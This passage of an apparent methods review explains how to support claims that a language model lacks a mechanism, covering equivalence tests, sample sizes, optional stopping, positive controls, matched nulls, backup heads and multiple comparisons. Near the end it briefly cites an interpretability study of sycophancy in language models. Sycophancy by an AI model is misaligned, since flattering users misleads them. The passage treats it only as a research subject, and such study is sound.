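The correction also changes the result for the GPTQ paper. The paper didn't report its churn, so Singh estimated it from similar comparisons and found that 1,838 questions would be enough if churn was at the low end of the typical range. With the corrected formula, about 1,890 are needed even at the low end. The other ten claims still pass. The corrected formula also shows that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes slightly fewer questions than establishing equivalence, whereas Singh states that it takes more.

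### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Interpretability researchers often generate prompts from templates, and an ablation may have similar effects on prompts from the same template. Each additional prompt then provides less information than an independent one would.

Suppose that the 400 prompts in the ablation example came from 20 templates, with 20 prompts each, and that the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. If there are $M$ prompts per template and the correlation is $\rho$, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative is

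$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (M-1)\rho} = \frac{400}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 138.$$

The standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.077, which widens the 90% interval around the observed average of 0.04 to between −0.086 and 0.166. The upper end now exceeds the margin of 0.15, so a result that looked negligible becomes inconclusive.

Writing more prompts from the same templates would help only a little. With 20 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number can never exceed 20/0.1 = 200, which is fewer than the 309 needed for 80% power. The researcher needs more templates, and 45 templates with 20 prompts each would be enough. To analyse the data correctly, the researcher can average the effects within each template and run the test on those averages, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates. (If the claim covers only these 20 templates, the differences between them are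 not sampling error, and the 400 prompts lose none of their value.)

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared six conditions in pairs using a test for independent samples, with 530 results per condition. But each set of 530 came from five models facing 106 scenarios, so results from the same model or scenario may be related. If every condition used the same scenarios, a paired analysis might have given narrower intervals. It is therefore hard to tell whether the published intervals are too narrow or too wide.

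Only three of the 15 pairs passed the equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points, while all 15 passed with a margin of 10. Sample size explains much of this difference. One of the published 90% intervals, from −3.6 to 4.7 points, implies that two identical conditions would have had about a 26% chance of passing at 5 points and about a 98% chance at 10.

Rerunning the same questions can't replace sampling new ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should use tools instead of reasoning at length, reports an equivalence test based on three runs of each condition. The researchers acknowledge that the runs differed because of server randomness and were not independent samples. Three such runs can measure how repeatable a score is, but not how much it would change with other questions. The researchers suggest that a better test would compare the two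 conditions on each of 5,000 problems, but they had not kept the records needed to match the answers.

Researchers sometimes need to sample several models as well as several test questions. GPTQ and a rival compression method, AWQ, both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five different samples of text, and tested the compressed models on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of text changed which method did better. On MMLU, the variation between text samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions. Testing one compressed model on thousands more questions would therefore measure that model more precisely but provide little information about the method. Similarly, testing a claim that a type of component is unimportant in models trained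 in a certain way requires several trained models.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas also assume that the researcher chooses the number of prompts in advance, but people often check the data as they come in and stop once the results seem clear enough.

Suppose a head's true effect is exactly at the margin of 0.15 logits, so a test should declare it negligible at most 5% of the time. A researcher checks the results after every 200 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the 90% interval fits inside the margin. Each check has about a 5% chance of giving the wrong verdict, and one wrong check is enough to end the study, so the overall chance of a wrong verdict is about 13%. If the researcher kept adding prompts and checking indefinitely, a wrong verdict would eventually be certain. A simple solution is to plan five checks and run each at the 1% level, which keeps the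 total risk below 5%.

Certified Interventional Fidelity, the method that Asiaee published in July 2026, allows any number of checks. It applies to scores with a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. For an experiment with a sample size chosen in advance, Asiaee uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores within that range. To estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ (here $\delta$ is the allowed error rate), the researcher needs

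$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an accuracy of ±0.02 with 95% confidence, this gives 4,612 runs. Asiaee warns that the rule does not permit repeated checks.

Researchers who want to check repeatedly need a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With 95% confidence, *all* of the intervals contain the true average, so researchers can safely stop at any point for any reason. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible sample sizes, giving the interval after $n$ runs a share proportional to $1/n^2$. These shares add up to 5% even if the experiment never ends. But the intervals are wide, so an accuracy of ±0.02 takes about 31,100 runs, nearly seven times as many as before.

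A second version needs far less data when the scores vary little. In this version, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against a proposed value for the average. After each run, the gambler gains or loses money depending on how far the score was above or below that value. If the proposed value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The confidence interval therefore contains every value against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, betting against a wrong value makes money quickly, so the interval soon shrinks.

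Asiaee tested both versions on simplified copies of the digit-recognising network described earlier and on circuits for the Mary-and-John task. For the circuits, the score was the share of the normal logit difference restored by replacing the circuit's activations on a corrupted prompt with those from the original prompt.

| Claim | Estimate | Runs needed, simple version | Runs needed, betting version |
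|---|---|---|---|
| A digit network with half of one layer's units agrees with the original at least 90% of the time | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| The same network agrees at least 95% of the time | 99.0% | 6,888 | 252 |
| A 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the logit difference | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 |
| The same circuit recovers at least 95% | 97.2% | More than 2,000 | 357 |

These claims took little data to support, partly because the estimates were well above the thresholds. A seven-head circuit with an estimate of 95.9% needed 1,545 runs to support the 95% claim, even with betting. When Asiaee swapped half of the digit network's retained units instead of a tenth, the data did not support the 90% claim for any simplified network.

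To check whether the intervals were reliable, Asiaee looked at the results after every ten runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Across 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time. The simple intervals always contained it, which suggests they are wider than necessary.

Asiaee also tried using more of the runs on interventions that seemed likely to expose failures, then reweighting the results so that they still described the original set of interventions. In a direct comparison with five repetitions, showing that one network agreed at least 90% of the time took a median of 1,217 runs with ordinary random sampling and 3,800 when the sampling adapted to earlier failures.

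Asiaee limits the recovery score to the range from 0 to 1, so a component that makes the answer worse scores zero, as if it had no effect. A researcher who uses this method to test for absence should allow negative scores, for example with a range from −1 to 1. Doubling the range quadruples the number of runs that Hoeffding's inequality requires, from 4,612 to 18,445 for an accuracy of ±0.02.

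## How can one tell that the experiment would have found the mechanism?

If a bug in a researcher's code prevents an ablation from running, the score stays the same on every prompt. The average effect and its standard error are then both zero, so the result passes an equivalence test at any margin, no matter how many prompts the researcher runs.

Drug researchers call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. According to US FDA guidance on control groups, a trial that finds a difference between two treatments has shown that it can detect one, but a trial that finds no difference has not. A claim that a model lacks a mechanism therefore needs separate evidence that the experiment would have found the mechanism if it were there.

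### Ablating the wrong thing

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) describes a subtler bug, found in an audit of existing code for zero ablation. Each attention layer in GPT-2 places its heads' outputs side by side in one list of numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. To remove a head, the code has to zero that head's part of the list before the projection. The audited code instead zeroed an equally long part of the result, after the projection had mixed the heads together, so it removed a little of every head's output without fully removing any head.

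Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated list of words. For example, after "apple river stone cloud. apple river stone", the model should predict "cloud". The score was the log-probability of the correct word, using the natural logarithm.

The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap, so a researcher using the faulty version would have missed all five of the most important heads. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

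The faulty version did change the model's logits, so checking that the intervention has some effect isn't enough. Huang's code includes automatic tests that the ablation zeroes exactly the chosen head's numbers, that it leaves the other heads unchanged, and that the original output returns once the ablation is switched off.

### Scores that cannot move

A correct ablation can still show no effect if the score has no room to change. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 addition problems right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy on them, whichever of the model's 144 heads a researcher tested.

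Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, so it had plenty of room to fall, but an ablation could still do a lot of damage without lowering it. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. On examples that Huang had not used to choose the heads, ablating one of the top five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 44% to 29%. If the correct word is still the model's top prediction at 29%, accuracy doesn't change.

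The log-probability can register damage in both tasks. On the addition problems it averaged −7.44, a probability of about 0.06%, and could have fallen further. But GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so even with a better score, ablating its heads can't show which heads a model would need to add correctly.

Generated text has the same weakness as accuracy. If the model always picks its most likely token, an intervention can change the probabilities a lot without changing the text, as long as the same token stays most likely at each step. Eftekharizadeh therefore doesn't count an effect of exactly zero on generated text as evidence of equivalence, and tests for equivalence only on the probabilities.

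Some scores can't respond to the thing being tested because of how they are defined. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined proposed mappings from one model's activations to another's. Linear CKA, a popular measure of similarity, compares the two sets of activations without using the mapping. When the researchers scrambled a mapping with a random rotation, CKA therefore stayed the same, even though the mapping's predictions became worse than always guessing the average. They got a useful answer only by changing one model's activations, carrying the change across with the mapping, and checking whether both models' outputs shifted in the same way. This test accepted the genuine mapping in all four language-model cases they tried and rejected every scrambled one.

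### Weak and unnatural removals

The choice of replacement value can also hide an effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a head's output as the sum of an average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. If a head adds the same numbers to the residual stream on every prompt, mean ablation and resample ablation will show no effect even if later layers depend on those numbers. That result would support the claim that the head carries no information about the prompt, but not that it plays no part in the task.

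In practice, zero and mean ablation often give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five Llama-3.1-8B heads that matter for school mathematics problems reduced performance on those problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) made the same comparison on grammar tests in seven models. The correlation between the damage from the two methods was 0.988 to 0.999 in five of them, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the first five models, the average activations were close to zero, so the two methods replaced activations with nearly the same values. In GPT-2, the averages were often well away from zero. Researchers can therefore check the average activations first to see quickly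 whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

Resample ablation disturbs the network more than mean ablation does. If a component's output has variance $\sigma^2$ across inputs, replacing it with its mean changes it by an amount with variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing it with its output on an unrelated input changes it by the difference between two independent values, which has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the typical change is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks of an image classifier, and significantly less in none.

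Huang points out that zeroing a head puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, so part of the measured effect may come from the disruption itself. This is mainly a problem for claims that a head matters. If the score barely changes even when a researcher removes a head abruptly, that is usually better evidence of absence than the same result from a gentle replacement. The exception is when a side effect of the removal raises the score and cancels out the drop. An absence claim is most convincing when the score stays within the margin under several kinds of removal.

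### Positive controls

A positive control tests the whole experiment at once. The researcher runs the experiment on a case where the mechanism is definitely present and checks that the experiment finds it.

Drug regulators have detailed rules for this. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to dangerous heart rhythms. Guidance from ICH, an international body that sets standards for drug trials, treats a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds as the threshold for concern. For a dedicated study that finds no such effect to count as evidence of safety, the same study should normally also detect the effect of another drug that is known to lengthen the interval. (The guidance allows exceptions, for example when researchers have measured the response at about twice the highest exposure expected in patients.)

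If the known drug's effect is very large, detecting it doesn't show that the study could have detected an effect of 5 milliseconds. The guidance suggests using a drug with an effect close to the threshold, or measuring a stronger drug's effect when it is not at its peak. The known drug should also have roughly its usual effect, because a smaller one suggests that the study underestimates effects in general.

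An ablation experiment might use a margin of 0.15 logits. If ablating a well-known head lowers the score by 3 logits, the code is probably working. But a head with a known effect close to 0.15 logits would be a much better test of whether the experiment can detect the smallest effects that matter.

Researchers rarely know for certain which mechanisms a trained model contains, so *InterpBench* (2024) builds models whose circuits are known in advance. Tan, Maynard and colleagues explain the procedure in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). A programmer writes an algorithm in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The Tracr compiler, which Shi and colleagues also used, turns the program into weights. These weights don't look much like those of ordinary models, so researchers train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with the same circuit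 but more realistic weights. They can then run a search on this model and measure how much of the circuit the search misses.

Tan and colleagues used 16 such cases to test methods that score each connection in a network by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Their main method had a median AUROC of 0.946, so in a typical case, a connection in the circuit scored higher than one outside it about 95% of the time. This is a good result, but AUROC measures how well the method ranks connections, not its sensitivity. To support an absence claim, a researcher would have to set a threshold score for counting a connection as part of the circuit and report what share of the true connections reach it. Tan and colleagues also limit their conclusions to models built in this way, and a search that works on these models could still fail on a large language model.

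*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* shows how a positive control can change the interpretation of a result. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many learned features, on layers of two small language models. They picked features that were especially active just before a particular token and tested whether removing each one harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could compare with controls, 45% passed the test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but associated with other tokens.

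Some of the other 55% may have a specific role that the test missed. To find out how many it might have missed, the researchers also removed directions they had constructed to influence the prediction of the token.

| Model | Features that passed | Control features that passed | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 40% | 0% | The test detected 90% of the constructed directions |
| Pythia-410M | 50% | 1% | Often gave the wrong relative effect, so the test's sensitivity is unknown |

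For the larger model, the researchers therefore can't say what a failed test means. For the smaller one, if the test detects real features as reliably as it detects constructed directions and never gives a false positive, then about 44% of the features have a specific role (0.40/0.90), and the test missed only about 4% of all features. But real features may have weaker effects than constructed directions, so the test may have missed more. When the researchers instead switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% of the features in the two models passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Many features that seemed to have no specific role under one intervention showed one under the other.

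### Matched nulls

A matched null is a control intervention that is the same size and kind as the real one but lacks the specific content being tested. Kousar and Zia used matched nulls to study MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention and Mamba components.

Mean ablation is equivalent to adding a list of numbers to a block's output, namely the average output minus the actual one. For their main null, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order. This disturbs the network just as strongly and in the same place, but in a way that is unrelated to what the block computed. If the two interventions do equal damage, the damage probably reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

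In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block. But the shuffled version, which served as the null, reduced accuracy by 1.29 points. Without the null, a researcher would have called that block the most important in the model.

They then tested whether the real ablations and the nulls were equivalent on average across all 12 blocks. They chose a margin of 0.10 percentage points after a pilot but before the main runs. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to 0.016, well inside the margin. To show that the comparison could detect a difference, they repeated it on two classifiers that use only attention, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. In the table, a positive average difference means the real ablation did more damage than the null.

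| Model | Average damage from ablating one block | Average difference from the null | Largest difference for one block, in either direction | Typical difference relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | −0.02 points | 0.19 points | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | +0.07 points | 1.25 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | −0.11 points | 8.75 points | 0.91 |

The comparison clearly detects differences in individual blocks, but the controls show that averaging across blocks can hide them. In Swin-T, the real ablation did more damage than the null in some blocks and less in others, and these differences largely cancelled out. The 90% interval for the average, 0.02 to 0.12, extends only just past the margin, so Swin-T almost passed the equivalence test despite large differences in individual blocks.

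MambaVision-T also had an advantage under a fixed margin, because ablating its blocks did so little damage in the first place. Relative to that damage, the differences were about as large as in Swin-T. Kousar and Zia accordingly conclude that removing a single block does little damage, most of which depends on where the block is, and not that the blocks' content is unimportant. (Removing all six attention blocks together cost 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for a matched null.)

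The results depended heavily on the number of shuffles and the choice of replacement values. With a single shuffle, ablating the first block of Swin-T appeared to do 1.65 points more damage than its null, but with ten shuffles the difference fell to 0.32. The replacement values have to suit the inputs. When Kousar and Zia gave MambaVision-T larger images, the real ablations did 0.23 points more damage than the nulls on average. This difference disappeared when they reused the average outputs from the smaller images as replacements.

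### Why an absence claim needs a positive control

Matched nulls protect researchers from reporting a mechanism that isn't there. Huang, for example, compared the top five heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads. Ablating the top five had an average effect of 0.412, while the random sets averaged 0.029. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the top five, so the effect is larger than one would expect from ablating five heads at random.

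*When Circuits Are Too Broad* proposes a broader set of checks, called mechanistic unit tests after the small automatic tests that programmers write for their code. The effect of intervening on a circuit should:

- survive irrelevant changes to the wording of the prompts;
- disappear on similar prompts that shouldn't involve the mechanism;
- leave the model's other abilities intact;
- exceed the effect of cheap alternatives with the same budget.

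The proposal also recommends plotting the effect on the target behaviour against the damage to other behaviours as the intervention gets stronger. In a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, measuring only the target behaviour could hide failures involving particular words and negation.

These are good checks on a claim that a circuit exists, but they provide little support for a claim that one doesn't. In the earlier example, where a bug kept the ablation from running, the ablation has no effect, and neither does a matched null that uses the same code. These matching results look like evidence that the component does nothing specific. If the researcher also ablates a component that is known to matter and again sees no effect, the bug becomes obvious.

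A researcher who claims that a mechanism is absent needs positive controls most, because a search that never finds anything will pass every null control. If a paper reports only nulls, readers can't tell whether its negative results come from a missing mechanism or from a search that can't detect one. Nulls matter most for a claim to have found a mechanism, since a search that reports one everywhere will pass every positive control.

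### Stating the assumptions

Even an experiment with good controls supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu call these identification assumptions, a term from economics, and summarise their argument as "validation is not identification". An ablation shows what changed when the researcher intervened. The researcher needs further assumptions to conclude that a particular mechanism caused the change, or that no mechanism was there.

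They want researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the main ones failed. Five of the ten papers they sampled treated a measure of performance as if it settled the causal question, and three did so in part. They also had two people assess 30 papers, and neither found a section on identification assumptions. But the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the full papers may contain such sections.

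Lin and Liu give an example of how an unstated assumption can undermine an absence claim. When other researchers trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Anyone who searched only the smaller one for one of those features might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

Most of the assumptions they list concern claims that a mechanism exists. For an absence claim based on ablation, the main ones are:

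| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the intended component and nothing else. | Automatic tests of the code, like Huang's |
| It removes everything relevant that the component contributes. | Several kinds of replacement value |
| Side effects of the replacement don't cancel out the loss. | Several kinds of replacement value, and more than one score |
| The score would move by at least the margin if the component mattered that much. | A score with room to change, and a positive control with an effect near the margin |
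| Other components don't make up for the loss. | Ablating components together |
| The prompts would make the model use the mechanism. | Positive controls on the same kind of prompt |

Researchers often can't test every assumption, but they can still say how much of the claim would hold without the untested ones. For example, if other components might have compensated for the loss of a head, the experiment can still show that removing the head on its own has a negligible effect, but not that the head does nothing in the intact model.

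## Could backups or many small effects hide a mechanism?

Backups and many small effects can both hide a mechanism. The best-known example comes from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already looked much like ordinary name movers, while the others had more varied attention patterns.

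Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that can cope with damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a named athlete played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed, and how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected the logit to fall by more than the direct contribution, but in most layers it fell by less. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and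 late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes offset about 70% of the loss in the logit.

### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small again to see whether they could find the backups automatically. On their prompts the logit difference averaged 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, even though those heads had been contributing about 2.52 logits directly.

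The eight backups offset part of the loss, as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. The other 133 heads offset slightly more, with their contribution rising from −0.77 to +0.39. That group includes the negative name movers, which normally make the correct name less likely.

One margin discussed earlier, a tenth of the natural input change, would be about 0.51 logits here. With enough prompts, the three most important heads would therefore pass an equivalence test as negligible, even when a researcher removes all three together.

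| Heads ablated | Sum of the falls when ablated one at a time | Fall when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating a single backup has an average effect of about 0.05 logits, well inside the 0.15 margin used in earlier examples. Removing the backups along with the name movers does almost twice the damage that the single ablations would suggest. Even then, about half of the logit difference remains and the model still gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name on 71% of prompts, so these 11 heads are not the whole mechanism.

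To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed. The head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the change in all the model's logits when the researcher ablates head $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u \mid S}$ is the change when the researcher ablates $u$ after already ablating the set $S$ of name movers. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change as its variance across tokens, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives those tokens and averaged over prompts. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions, and a backup scores high.

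They tested how well different measures rank the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They scored each measure by ROC-AUC (called AUROC in the previous section), where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient-based measures in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
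| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Exposing the backups depends on which three heads are removed. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, overall change to the output and depth. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40. An ablation can also make the remaining components count for more by changing how normalisation rescales the residual stream. With the scaling held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so the result is not a side effect of normalisation.

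Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, the method can miss backups. It ranked only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads, and six in its top 20. But some of the other high-scoring heads probably compensate too. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups instead.

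The method also requires removing a main mechanism, so it can't find backups for one nobody has identified. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker too. In 12 tests covering four types of main head, the correlation between a head's score and how much it repaired was positive 11 times but averaged only 0.12.

### Two heads and an OR gate

A small example shows why testing heads one at a time can fail completely. Suppose that heads A and B each output 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and that a later part of the network computes

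$$\text{score} = 3\,\big[1 - \max(0,\; 1 - A - B)\big].$$

This is an OR gate, because either head is enough to produce the full score of 3 logits.

| Head A | Head B | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 3 | |
| Ablated | Active | 3 | 0 |
| Active | Ablated | 3 | 0 |
| Ablated | Ablated | 0 | −3 |

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds a gate of this kind into a tiny transformer and reports that none of its three search methods identifies both inputs.

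Each head would pass TOST as negligible at any margin, and adding prompts wouldn't change that. The checks in the previous section wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the ablation code works, the score has plenty of room to fall, and the experiment would detect a head with an effect near the margin. Removing A or B alone does have a negligible effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that either head is uninvolved, because together they produce the entire score.

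Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements of single heads can fail in the same way. Let $q$ be 1 when the main mechanism is present and 0 when it is gone. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup and $n$ the activation of an irrelevant head, both normally 1. The score is

$$q + (1-q)\,b,$$

which doesn't depend on $n$ at all. In the intact model $q$ is 1, so the score is 1 whatever $b$ is. The backup and the irrelevant head then have the same activation, and ablating either has no effect. Their gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each activation, are both zero. No formula based on these three quantities can tell the heads apart. Once the researcher removes the main mechanism, the score equals $b$, so ablating the backup destroys it while ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

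The proof covers perfectly dormant backups and measurements of one head at a time. Real backups are easier to detect. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers identified backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, without any ablation. Ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name gave 0.96, although this requires knowing what a name mover does.

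Another way to expose an OR gate is to start from an altered prompt on which neither head gives its signal, then restore the heads one at a time. Restoring either A or B alone raises the score from 0 to 3. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines restoring with ordinary ablation, because ablating one head can miss an OR gate and restoring one head can miss an AND gate. With an AND gate, the score needs both heads, so restoring one does nothing, but ablating one destroys the score.

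Restoration is less useful for heads whose output changes when other heads are removed. One backup head in GPT-2 small directly contributes 0.07 logits in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Restoring its normal output would bring back only the smaller contribution. A researcher can instead remove the known main heads first, then run TOST on the *additional* effect of removing the suspected backup. Passing TOST both with and without the main heads supports a stronger claim than passing in the intact model alone, as long as the report states which heads were removed.

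### Do backups really switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components are usually active all along, rather than idle until something fails. On their account, a later component counteracts an earlier signal, and when an ablation weakens that signal, the later component counteracts it less.

They vary the strength of the earlier signal continuously instead of removing it. At strength $\lambda = 1$ the earlier heads have their normal output, at −1 they have their output on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 they are halfway between. The proposed law for a later component's contribution is

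$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$, so it contributes more as the signal weakens. If, say, "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 logits when the signal is at zero. It would pass an equivalence test on its own, just as a dormant backup would.

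In four chat models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The backups that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

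A switch should produce a flat response followed by a bend, while a proportional response should produce a straight line. When Gong and colleagues removed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the name movers' output, the average effect of ablating a backup was 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits, respectively. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. Ahmad and colleagues also found smooth responses, but in the four chat models, slightly curved lines predicted the responses at intermediate strengths better than straight lines did. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a single abrupt switch than for an exactly proportional response.

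But both experiments average over many prompts, so a backup that switched on abruptly, but at a different point on each prompt, would still look smooth in the average. Measuring individual heads on individual prompts at many signal strengths would be a better test.

It would also help to know what the later heads respond to. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares fully ablating a group of main heads with removing only their direct input to selected later heads. Suppressing heads, which resemble the negative name movers, pushed less against the answer when they lost that direct input, as expected if they simply counteract it. Backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but hardly changed when they lost only the direct input. They may still respond in proportion to a signal that reaches them through other components.

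The eight "backups" in GPT-2 small may not all work the same way. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the four that resemble name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another backup's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. It seems most likely that compensation has several sources and that releasing the suppressing heads accounts for a large share of it.

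An absence claim may be accurate if it says that a truly dormant head plays no part in the intact model's behaviour. That would be false of a counterweight, whose near-zero effect comes from two influences that happen to balance.

### Many small effects

A mechanism can also go undetected without any backups if it consists of many components with small effects. Suppose that 100 heads each contribute 0.03 logits to a total score of 3. Each effect is far inside a margin of 0.15, so with enough prompts all 100 heads would pass the equivalence test, even though removing all of them would reduce the score to zero.

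Adding up the single effects doesn't solve the problem, because components interact. For two components,

$$\Delta_{AB} = \Delta_A + \Delta_B + I_{AB},$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither single ablation reveals. In the OR gate both single effects are zero and the interaction is −3. Larger sets have an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. To claim that a set is negligible, a researcher therefore has to ablate the whole set together and test the joint effect against the margin.

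Ablating several components together can have a smaller or larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, ablated ten important heads together. The joint effect was 0.96 times the sum of the single effects for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The ten heads still accounted for only 1.6 to 4.4% of the full layer's effect, which suggests that the effect comes from many small contributions.

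*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated much larger groups. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, it removed a community of 443 of the 1,024 heads that helps the model continue repeated text. This destroyed 97.1% of the ability, while removing the same number of heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%. That small loss is far better evidence that those outside heads matter little as a group than 443 separate ablations with small effects would have been.

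A negligible joint effect doesn't show that each component in the set has a negligible effect. Removing a name mover together with a negative name mover could leave the score almost unchanged because their effects cancel. Researchers who want to make a claim about each component as well as the set have to test each component separately and the set as a whole.

### Testing many components

Claiming that every component in a fixed list is negligible needs no correction, as explained earlier, but it costs power. If each of 12 independent tests has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all 12 pass is

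$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28.$$

So even when all 12 components truly have no effect, the study would usually fail to establish it. For an 80% chance that all of them pass, each test needs a power of about 98%. With the earlier margin of 0.15 logits and standard deviation of 0.9, this takes about 580 prompts, compared with 390 for a power of 90%. (Tests that use the same prompts are often correlated, which changes these figures.)

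A researcher who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and lists those that pass the equivalence test needs to correct for multiple comparisons. If each test has a 5% error rate and 20 heads have effects exactly as large as the margin, one of them will be listed by mistake on average. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one mistake to 5%, but it raises the number of prompts needed for 80% power per head from 309 to about 790.

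The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of mistakes on the list, known as the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05k/M$, and lists the first $k$ components. Ahmad and colleagues used this method to identify components with non-zero slopes, and it works equally well with p-values from TOST. A list of 100 heads declared negligible could still contain about five that aren't.

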